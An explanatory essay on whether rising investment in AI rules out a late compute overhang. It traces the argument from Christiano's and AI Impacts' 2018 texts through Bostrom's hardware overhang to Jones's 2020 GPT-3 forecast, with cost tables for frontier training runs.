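# Investment responsiveness as an argument against late compute overhangs

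## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Building modern artificial intelligence takes large amounts of computation, or compute, so a developer whose budget suddenly rises a thousandfold can build a much stronger system than any before it. Forecasters worry about this happening just as transformative AI comes within reach, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A compute overhang is compute that is available, or that somebody could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses for the AI systems that could benefit from it. A late compute overhang is one that still exists when transformative AI is near, so that the amount of compute used for AI can jump at that point.

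People who expect a more gradual path have a reply, which goes back to an essay that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in February 2018. It has three premises:

1. AI is visibly valuable before it is transformative.
2. Capital responds to that value, so spending on AI rises early.
3. Spending is then so high that it cannot multiply a thousandfold at the end.

If all three hold, there is no late compute overhang from spending, but any one of them could fail on its own. AI might earn almost nothing until it is nearly transformative, leaving investors no early value to respond to. Investors might also see the value but hold back or move too slowly, in which case investment responsiveness (how quickly and fully spending on AI rises when AI becomes more valuable or promising) would be low. Finally, spending might rise early and fast but from so low a base that a rich company could still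 multiply it many times over.

The main argument for the second premise is that companies seek profit. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. On the day it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. The jump is possible only because the managers ignored an obvious source of profit for years, and AI companies have strong reasons not to do that.

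### What compute buys

A model needs compute at two stages. In training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. Running the trained model, which researchers call inference, takes more compute for every answer. Training takes far more chips than running one copy of the model. In a comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a reader guesses that OpenAI used about 10,000 graphics chips to train GPT-4 and that one copy runs on about eight. On those figures, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ends.

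More inference compute allows more or faster copies of a model, while more training compute produces a more capable model. It is not obvious that extra copies or speed can substitute for greater capability. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a standard growth model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a renowned expert, and finds this implausible.

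Training compute helps because larger models trained on more data perform better, in a fairly regular way. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), investments in compute have reliably improved capabilities. The paper also cites the AI pioneer Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods that can use more compute have tended to beat methods that rely on knowledge researchers built in by hand. Extra compute also lets researchers run more experiments on new algorithms.

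Money is only one way to get more out of training. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the quantity that matters as a product:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Computation per dollar rises as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find training methods that reach the same result with fewer arithmetic operations. Because the terms multiply, a tenfold rise in any of them raises the total tenfold, and their logarithmic growth rates add.

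*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses growth rates from the research group Epoch AI, in which training compute grows fivefold a year, hardware efficiency 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If hardware efficiency here means computation per dollar, spending must grow about 3.7-fold a year. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency together make effective compute grow fifteenfold a year, and spending accounts for nearly half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A limit on spending would therefore restrict much of this growth, but the gain from algorithms is also large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and, at that threefold rate, only about 1,000 two years later. The threefold figure is also the least certain of these numbers. According to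 Tadepalli, published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

### Spending headroom

Spending headroom is the most that anyone could spend on AI at short notice, divided by what they spend now. A thousandfold jump in spending, or three orders of magnitude, is possible only if headroom is at least 1,000.

Spending on a $5 million training run could grow a thousandfold to $5 billion, which one large firm can pay if its directors decide to. An industry that already spends $500 billion a year could not grow its spending a thousandfold, because $500 trillion is about five times gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year (about $100 trillion by Davidson's round figure). If we suppose, for illustration, that the world could find $1 trillion for AI at short notice, headroom is 200,000 in the first case and two in the second.

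This comparison is imperfect because $5 million is the price of one run and $500 billion is a whole industry's yearly spending. The cost of the largest training run (the most expensive training of one model up to a given date) depends on both total spending and the share of it that goes into that run. If the share is 1%, developers could in principle make the run a hundred times bigger without spending more, by moving chips from other work. Davidson treats the share as a main determinant of how sudden the transition is. In a simple version of the model, without any help from AI in research, the effective compute of the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share can still rise, and by about 0.4 once it cannot. The third premise therefore requires both that total spending is high and that the largest run already uses a good part of it.

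Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson finds anything from ten to a hundred million times plausible. If 10,000 is right, a headroom of 1,000 would let developers cross three of the four orders of magnitude by increasing spending alone, while a headroom of two would get them less than a tenth of the way, counting in orders of magnitude.

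At 3.7-fold growth a year, spending takes a little over five years to rise a thousandfold. Investors who move at that pace have to start about five years before transformative AI arrives to use up a headroom of 1,000, so AI has to look valuable, or at least promising, that early. Chip supply is a further constraint. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2024 even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. Such delays slow the early response that the second premise requires, but they also slow any last-minute rush, because extra money doesn't raise compute if it can't buy chips.

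### The older worry about cheap hardware

The word "overhang" predates the argument about spending and at first had little to do with budgets. In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* discussed a forecast that several AI researchers had made in various forms. The forecast was that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060.

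The doubtful step is from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk, Sandberg noted that computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps getting cheaper long after it is good enough, and when somebody finally finds the right program, there is enough spare computing power to run many copies of it, or very fast ones. Sandberg called this a hardware overhang and thought it could produce a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, the first human-level AI will run close to the limit of what researchers can afford, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. Sandberg therefore concluded that an early transition would be gradual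 and a late one sharp, and found it hard to make a coherent case for one that was late but smooth.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the same possibility in 2012. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained that AIs could then copy themselves across the available machines until they outnumbered people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its widest audience. Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* summarise his reasoning that hardware might offer very little resistance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. Effort would also rise, since AI that reached human level would attract interest and investment.

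That last step is where the later argument parts company with Bostrom. If investment arrives only after human-level AI, there is a great deal of hardware left to buy. If it arrives years before, because weaker AI is already worth paying for, most of the buying has already happened. A participant in the same reading group came close to saying this. Given that hardware is cheap and helpful and can partly replace good software, the participant wrote, it would be surprising if a project near human level were not already using a lot of it. Another participant answered that the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier methods that extra hardware does nothing until the algorithm works, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why AI should have such a sharp threshold. I think of no better short statement of the crux than

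 this exchange, which turns on whether extra compute makes mediocre algorithms useful. Where it does, buyers absorb cheap hardware as it appears, and a late transition can be smooth after all.

### Which overhang the argument addresses

Usage has since drifted. The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the writer's friends, when asked, most often took "hardware overhang" to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this meaning as useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. It suggests using the term to mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. The term can therefore have three quite different meanings.

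- Unspent money. Developers, investors or governments could pay for far more compute than they now buy.
- Idle or misused hardware. The chips exist, but they stand unused or do other work. This is close to the original sense, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as large quantities of hardware that people can divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists.
- Undiscovered algorithms. A new method would get much more out of the compute that developers already have.

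The argument from investment responsiveness is about unspent money. It also partly applies to idle hardware, since owners of chips will rent them to AI developers if AI pays better than other uses. But it doesn't apply to chips that AI companies already use to serve customers and could switch to one giant training run, or to the copies of a new model that can run on the cluster that trained it.

The argument does not rule out undiscovered algorithms, and high spending may even increase the effect of discovering one. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software improves the whole existing stock of chips, while better hardware design improves only new ones. The same tenfold gain in software efficiency therefore adds far more effective compute to a world with many AI data centres than to one with few.

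Law can also create an overhang. If a government caps the size of training runs and then lifts the cap, developers may be able to scale up quickly. AI Impacts measures this kind of overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. The second premise fails by design in this case, because the cap prevents investment from responding.

### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI with overwhelming influence. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year (quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020). Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output now takes roughly 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. In a fast takeoff,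 powerful AI arrives without such a period of large earlier effects. In the passage of Christiano's essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

Bostrom defined the same terms differently. In *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A six-year transition could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and the two definitions would also cover different periods. The choice of period matters for overhangs because Christiano's includes the years before human-level AI, when investors still have time to respond.

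The argument about spending and the forecast of a slow takeoff support each other, so it is easy to reason in a circle. Someone who assumes that AI will have large early effects has already assumed the first premise, and cannot then use the absence of an overhang as independent evidence that takeoff will be slow. The claim that AI will be valuable early needs separate evidence.

The argument also doesn't strictly need a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could progress steadily and still have no major effect on the whole economy until it is almost transformative, because it starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose that the AI sector quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3%. When the sector reaches about half the size of the rest of the economy, world output is only about two thirds higher than it was four years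 earlier, but it doubles within the following year. By Christiano's definition, this is not a slow takeoff. But investors would have seen AI revenue quadruple every year and would have had plenty of time to invest.

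## 2018: the first statements of the argument

The research project AI Impacts set out the argument on 23 February 2018 in a review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) set out the argument the next day. Grace noted in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), which announced the review, that Christiano had much the same idea at the same time.

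Both texts are organized as replies to a list of arguments that AI will improve suddenly. The remarks about investment are scattered among these replies, so a reader has to piece the three premises together.

### Why a slightly worse AI would already be valuable

Christiano starts by claiming that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The first claim is close to a truism, but the second is a strong form of the premise about early value and holds only if usefulness rises roughly in step with technical quality.

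Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because chimpanzees are closely related to us but can't do work such as designing a power station. If AI develops the same way, the last system before the transformative one might be worth very little, and nobody would have paid much for it. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't optimizing for this kind of usefulness, while AI designers are. In passages he and Yudkowsky went through in 2021, he observes that features of a technology change abruptly all the time when nobody is optimizing them. If general ability is a great help, AI designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it as early as possible, so the first general systems will be weak. AI Impacts gives nearly the same answer, and adds that humans may owe their success less to superior individual brains than to language and other ways of pooling knowledge.

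The review also gives more mundane reasons to expect early value. A machine that can't replace a worker can often still help one, as navigation computers help drivers. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't always work. A computer may react much faster than a person, but if it can't drive safely, a human driver has no way to use that speed. People also differ in skill, and a machine's advantage differs from task to task, so there is no single point at which AI becomes competitive with humans.

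This argument assumes that developers looking for useful improvements find them in small steps. A later post, *continuing the takeoffs debate*, questions whether people will keep pursuing every simple yet powerful change to their AIs. If they overlook one for years, usefulness can jump once they find it, even though everyone was already trying to increase it.

The argument also assumes that useful systems reach customers. Christiano expected deployment to speed up gradually too, with intermediate AI taking less time to deploy than the AI of the time but more than powerful AI. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that progress could accelerate inside laboratories before it has much effect on the economy. Outside investors would then see little revenue to respond to, although the laboratory itself would know how capable its systems were.

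Christiano did not present any of this as certain. Several years later, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In his view, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger impact sooner, not that it takes a long time to matter.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano's essay makes the claim about investment in two places. One is a reply to the idea that AGI might emerge as a side-effect of other work, in which case people would invest in AGI only after it appeared. Christiano's answer, as Yudkowsky and Christiano quote it, is "I expect people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily." This requires investors to anticipate AGI, but AI need not be earning money yet.

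The argument also appears in Christiano's reply to what both texts call "train vs. test", the claim that whoever trains the first powerful AI can immediately use the training chips to run a great many copies of it. Christiano replies that before anybody can train a very powerful AI, somebody else can train a slightly worse one. If a developer can raise $X for an AGI capable of world conquest, he argues, then a budget of $X/2 would almost certainly have paid for itself half a year earlier. It would have bought a less powerful AGI that could still transform the world and earn its owner enormous profits for six months.

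The argument also has a military version. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less at an earlier date, gained a fairly large advantage, and used it to take what the owner had. This version depends less on markets, since a government that fears its rivals doesn't need paying customers. But it assumes that a partial advantage can be used, which isn't true of every weapon.

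The passage takes a single step back in time. Applying the same rule again gives $X/4 a year before the final project, $X/8 eighteen months before, and in general

spending worth raising *n* half-years earlier = $X / 2ⁿ

The sum worth spending halves with each six months further back from the final project, so over five years it falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the final project costs $100 billion, it was worth spending $25 billion a year earlier, about $6 billion two years earlier and about $98 million five years earlier. The rule therefore allows a thousandfold rise in spending but excludes a sudden one, because spending at most doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. That is only slightly faster than the 3.7-fold annual growth that follows from Epoch AI's recent figures.

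Each repetition of the step is a new claim, however. Christiano's step goes from an AI that could take over the world to one that could transform it. The next has to go from the transformative AI to something weaker, and by the tenth the system may be quite modest, but it still has to repay its cost before a better one displaces it. Investors may also pass up a system that was worth funding. They have to notice the opportunity, believe in it and have the money, so the forecast about foresight matters to the rule as well.

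### Where the halving stops

How far back the rule applies depends on how quickly income falls for earlier projects. Suppose, for illustration, that the $100 billion project earns $1 trillion in its first six months. The table compares three ways income might fall for cheaper, earlier projects. In the last column, income is proportional to cost, except that projects costing less than $30 billion earn nothing.

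| Time before the final project | Cost ($ billion) | Income if it halves at each step | Income if it falls to a quarter at each step | Income with a threshold at $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 months | 50 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 year | 25 | 250 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 18 months | 12.5 | 125 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 2 years | 6.25 | 62.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.098 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0 |

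If halving a project's cost also halves its income, every project earns ten times what it costs, and the rule can apply to earlier and earlier projects indefinitely. With the threshold, the rule works only once, because a $50 billion project is very profitable but a $25 billion project produces nothing anyone wants. Investors therefore have no earlier profit to pursue. In 2021, Yudkowsky replied to the passage by arguing, essentially, that AI has thresholds of this kind.

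The middle case has no threshold, but the rule still fails after three steps because a project two years before the end would cost more than it earns. A smooth value curve is therefore not enough, since income must also not fall much faster than cost does.

This case fits the rates in the previous section if income is proportional to effective compute. Hardware and algorithms together improve about fourfold a year, or twofold in six months. An investor six months earlier therefore has half the money, and each dollar buys about half as much effective compute. That gives the investor about a quarter of the effective compute, so income falls to about a quarter at each step.

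Income might fall much more slowly than that. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need ten thousand times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. If so, then at a factor of four per step, a developer could afford the earlier system a little over three years sooner, for about a hundredth of the money. If income tracks the share of tasks, it would be a fifth as large, so the early project would earn more per dollar. On those numbers, Christiano's rule holds for at least three years back. But at the top of Davidson's range for the compute gap, the early system would arrive more than six years before the final one.

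Suppose developers would spend $100 million on such projects anyway, for other reasons. In the threshold case, they have no profit motive to spend more until six months before the end, when $50 billion becomes worth spending, so spending can jump 500-fold. In the middle case, spending can jump 125-fold between two years and eighteen months before the end, and then rises another eightfold.

Investors who expect the threshold might still fund a $25 billion project at a loss to learn how to build the $50 billion one. Their investment would then depend on people seeing AGI coming, as Christiano forecasts, rather than on the weaker system's profits. They would need some idea of where the threshold lies, and the project would have to bring them closer to it.

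If customers take a year to adopt a new system, a developer with a six-month lead won't collect six months of absurd profits, even if the system is very valuable. The rule works best for AI that people can use immediately, and Christiano expected AI to become like that only gradually.

### Gains that nobody would leave unused

AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion without the six-month figure. It considers the "brain scaling" argument, which says that if humans differ from other hominids mainly in having larger brains, a modest increase in hardware might make an AI disproportionately better. AI Impacts replies that if more hardware generally brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. It would be surprising if they left such a cheap improvement unused until the end.

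A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book had already said much the same. The reply requires weaker assumptions about profit than Christiano's rule does. It assumes only that developers want better systems and find hardware a cheap way to get them, not that they can recoup the whole cost of a project within months.

The word "generally" matters in the reply, though. If extra hardware does little for weak systems and a great deal for strong ones, nobody has a reason to buy it early. AI Impacts accepts that there could be a jump if the opportunity to get outsized results from hardware appeared suddenly, but knows of no particular reason to expect this unless something else jumps first, as with the discovery of a single, simple algorithm for intelligence. That would be a case of undiscovered algorithms, which investment cannot use up in advance.

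People may also already have the algorithm and lack only the hardware to run it at sufficient scale. AI Impacts mentions that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might be such an algorithm. This case is the closest to a late compute overhang, in which developers know the method and somebody suddenly buys enough hardware. AI Impacts notes that people have traditionally expected continuous progress here but that some argue for a jump, and it defers the question to a "forthcoming section". The text as updated in May 2020 still calls that section forthcoming. The review is therefore weaker support for the argument about spending than its general scepticism about jumps might suggest.

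AI Impacts compares running many copies of a system after training to releasing a new audio player. Millions of people can install the player within days, but not much changes because it replaces a slightly inferior one on each machine. Fast copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could produce one. Human-level software in 2018 would have been different, since it would have been much better than whatever the world's computers were then doing and might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware. This reply to "train vs. test" and Christiano's both assume that a nearly equivalent system is already in use.

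### Paying for a threshold

The value of a technology can jump at a threshold even if the technology improves continuously, which seems to defeat the argument. Boats may improve continuously, for example, but at some point a boat becomes good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if people expect outsized gains from a particular advance, they will put more effort into it, until the cost of the effort offsets a large part of the gains.

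The review uses guns as an example. Suppose that current guns shoot bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500 metres per second than at just under, while other increases in speed would help only slightly. Manufacturers would then be willing to build the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to make.

To use made-up prices, suppose the ordinary gun is worth $1,000 and costs about that, while the fast one is worth $100,000. The fast gun would cost $1 million to make today, but the cost halves every year. After three years it costs $125,000, which is still more than it is worth. After four it costs $62,500, and somebody makes it. Speed has jumped fivefold and the value of a gun a hundredfold, but value per dollar has risen only 1.6-fold. It could not have risen more than twofold, because a year earlier the fast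 gun cost more than it was worth.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, had stated the general idea three years earlier. If possible projects all get a little cheaper every year, a project that is a great deal this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. On this model, new technology can suddenly be very good, but only if it is also very expensive.

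This is a good argument that value for money won't jump, but a much weaker one that spending won't. In the example, spending per gun jumps from $1,000 to $62,500 in a single step because the threshold is worth paying for. People do work towards the threshold before anyone crosses it, and if crossing it takes years of research and construction, spending will rise years in advance. But if crossing it takes only one sufficiently large purchase of compute, spending will jump at nearly the same time as transformative AI arrives, as in a late compute overhang.

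AI Impacts says that the argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well supported it is. The one supporting case it gives is nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. By that measure, the first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram. They were not clearly better than earlier explosives in explosive power per dollar.

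| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average including development | $111,000 |

The higher nuclear figure comes from dividing about $20 billion, in 2014 dollars, among nine bombs of 20,000 tons each. The lower one comes from an anecdote about the cost of a single bomb. Early bombs cost 1.6 times as much per ton as TNT on the lower figure and more than ten times as much on the higher one. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak. The conventional prices are a quarter of a century older than the bombs and cover only the explosive material, so they may be much too low. Cost per ton may also be the wrong measure. Grace points out that a nuclear weapon needs one aircraft, while an equivalent load of ordinary bombs needs many, so the cost of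 destroying a target may have fallen more abruptly.

Grace also doubts that the case supports the investment story at all. A few years before the bomb, even physicists generally didn't think it was possible, so nobody had considered the investment and rejected it as too expensive. Once people took the possibility seriously, they judged it worth a significant fraction of GDP.

I would go further, in the sense that

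 the case counts against smooth spending: the American programme went from nothing to about $20 billion within a few years, on the strength of a scientific discovery. Christiano, for his part, regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern of gradual improvement.

### Whether either text sets a thousandfold limit

The 2018 texts contain very little about the remaining premise, that spending will be too high to multiply a thousandfold at the end. AI Impacts comes closest with its remark about "extremely large amounts of hardware", but an amount can be extremely large by historical standards and still leave room for much more. For example, a $1 billion project would have been enormous in 2018, but a rich government could have paid for one a hundred times bigger. AI Impacts does not compare spending on AI with company budgets or gross world product, and it does not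 mention a thousandfold limit.

Christiano does not give a number for "invest heavily" either. In the passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss, the only thousandfold figure is for economic growth in a fast takeoff. The thousandfold limit on spending therefore looks like a later interpretation.

It also fits neither text very well. Christiano's rule is much stricter where it applies, because it allows only a doubling in the last six months, but it does allow a thousandfold increase over five years. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and treats jumps of more than about ten years as large and rare. If spending has been growing 3.7-fold a year, a thousandfold jump equals only a little over five years of progress and would not count as large. If spending has been growing 10% a year, the same jump equals more than seventy years.

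## 2020: GPT-3 and the claim that spending lagged far behind what was possible

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could also translate, do some arithmetic and pick up a new task from a few examples. OpenAI had fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to smaller models to relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. GPT-3's performance followed these laws, and the gains from size showed no sign of levelling off. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-3 was expensive by the standards of machine learning research but cheap by those of companies, armies or governments.

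This was awkward for the premise that capital responds early to value. If a few million dollars bought GPT-3, then a few hundred million would probably buy something much better, and several companies could have paid that out of their ordinary budgets. None of them had. By OpenAI's estimate, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind had published in 2017, so the largest runs had hardly grown in two and a half years. (That comparison is shaky, because Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero's compute hundreds of times lower.)

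### Jones's forecast

Two months later, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) feared that the world was already in an overhang, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". Jones defines an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. When somebody does realise, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. This is narrower than unspent money in general, because the cause has to be ignorance rather than a judgment that the returns are too low.

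Jones argues mostly by comparing budgets. He puts the cost of GPT-3's compute at $5 million and guesses that labour cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, which Jones rounds to $100 billion in all. A $1 billion project would have taken about 1% of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was much further from the market.

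Compute could also have been cheaper. The $5 million figure assumes data-centre chips at $10,000 each, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day (a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second). Jones calculates that consumer graphics cards could in theory cut this to $25, but suspects that other bottlenecks prevent it, because otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

Jones also lists obstacles, some of them more serious than others:

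- **Scaling laws.** OpenAI's researchers expected their formulas to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 had used 3,640, so a run 100 times larger would go about 36 times past that point.
- **Sequence length.** GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and in the simplest design the cost of reading more rises with the square of the length. Jones thought that researchers would solve this, but perhaps not within months.
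- **Data.** The data a model needs grows with the square root of compute, so a run 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens. Jones didn't expect this to be a limit, because the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that.
- **Chips and networks.** GPT-3 took about 500 chips working for a year, or roughly 1% of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in a quarter. Several projects 100 times larger could use up the whole supply, and connecting 500,000 chips is a different problem from connecting 500.
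- **Competition.** Nobody can patent a trained model, so if many companies build one, each may earn very little from it.

Above $1 billion per model, Jones admits to speculating. If a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute were obviously better than people at a wide range of work, investment would follow through ordinary market mechanisms. On paper this leaves room for another thousandfold rise, to $1 trillion. Jones doubts that markets as they stood could raise so much, but notes that the Apollo programme took a share of GDP that would be worth about $1 trillion today, so a government could. (Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the same year used a lower threshold, about 1% of US GDP.)

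Jones therefore partly accepts investment responsiveness. In this account, investment increases readily once the value is obvious to everyone, but it lags when a few people can see that larger models will work and the people who control the budgets can't.

### Why the firms with the money held back

One reader objected that Google and DeepMind are not stupid. Google had plenty of money and had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, so perhaps it had already trained such models in secret. Branwen replied that it had not, because its researchers did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks become generally intelligent when they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. In his account, Google Brain was too practical and short-term for such an expensive speculation, while DeepMind, also part of Google, expected to build intelligence piece by piece,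 modeled on the brain. OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind on those terms and had little to lose by betting on scale. He thought its rivals could copy the result but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

Other readers suggested that Google might be right. One doubted that GPT-3 would improve products such as Gmail's text prediction by enough to cover its cost. Jones answered that even if there was a 30% chance that larger models were not worth the money, it would be crazy not to spend a billion dollars on a 70% chance at a trillion-dollar technology. But this assumes that the first company to build the technology can keep much of the trillion dollars, which Jones's own point about competition puts in doubt.

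If the companies judged correctly that a $500 million model would lose money in 2020, they passed up no profit and the premise holds. If they were wrong about how the technology worked, competition and the profit motive failed to correct an expensive mistake for some years, which counts against the premise.

Later testimony from Google favours the second explanation. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a talk at Stanford, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "messed up" and "underinvested" in AI about eight years earlier. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin: Google 'messed up' by underinvesting in AI* quotes him at greater length. He adds that Google didn't take its own transformer paper very seriously or necessarily invest in scaling the compute, and that it was too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things. Branwen's account doesn't include this fear, which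 matters because a company can't earn anything from a product it won't release, however well it understands the technology. Brin was speaking with hindsight, though, and mainly about the years after 2017.

Branwen's early observations fit his explanation. He noted that by late October 2020 nobody had published a comparable model near GPT-3's size. In *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near* (2021), he wrote in July 2021 that there had been some imitation and catching up, but nothing much bigger, let alone 100 times bigger. He thought this was because nobody at the relevant corporations truly believed in scaling. By May 2022, when he wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritizing scaling, and he expected $10 million runs to become more and more common. He also expected fear of bad publicity to keep the large companies from giving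 the public direct access to their models. He was wrong about this, as ChatGPT's launch showed within months. In a later note he calls the launch the "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies, and adds that nobody, even inside OpenAI, had predicted it.

So the large companies reacted far more strongly to a popular product in late 2022 than to a striking research result in 2020. This gives some support to the claim that investment is responsive, but the companies were responding to value that customers had already demonstrated, which can appear years after the technical evidence.

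### How long the hundredfold rise took

Nine months after making the forecast, Jones called the post "shrill" and conceded that reality had fallen well short of these fears. Jones had reacted unusually strongly to GPT-3 but had treated that reaction as typical, and knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. Jones still thought there was a substantial chance of a project ten times larger within 18 months, the longest period that "measured in months" could mean, but considered a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely.

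The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of each model's final training run, in 2023 dollars. These estimates include electricity and the value that the hardware loses during the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

| Model | Published | Compute, GPT-3 = 1 | Cost ($ million) | Cost, GPT-3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
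| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 8 | 3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 68 | 40 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 161 | 30 | 15 |

Compute took three and a half years to rise a hundredfold. Even a tenfold rise took almost three years, so Jones's reduced forecast also failed, whether the 18 months are counted from the post or from the retraction. Cost rose more slowly than compute because chips improved. GPT-4 cost only 20 times as much as GPT-3, and the first run in Epoch AI's data to cost 100 times as much as GPT-3 was Grok 4, in July 2025, five years after GPT-3.

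Individual cost estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues consider theirs accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on graphics chips. But several other comparisons between GPT-3 and GPT-4 also come out at around twentyfold:

- Cloud rental prices give $78 million for GPT-4 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024), against $4.3 million for GPT-3 in *AI Trends in Depth*, a summary of the same report. That is an 18-fold rise.
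- Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware costs over a model's whole development, including experiments, rose from $4 million to $90 million, or about 22-fold.
- Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports an outside estimate of over $4.6 million for GPT-3, and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The ratio is again about 22.

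The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI also worked on the Stanford estimates. *Report on frontier model training* puts the cost of GPT-4 much higher, at $500 million, based partly on leaks about OpenAI's total spending on compute and data in 2022. That is 100 times Jones's $5 million figure for GPT-3, but the GPT-4 figure defines cost more broadly. It is about 33 times Jones's $15 million figure for compute and labour together.

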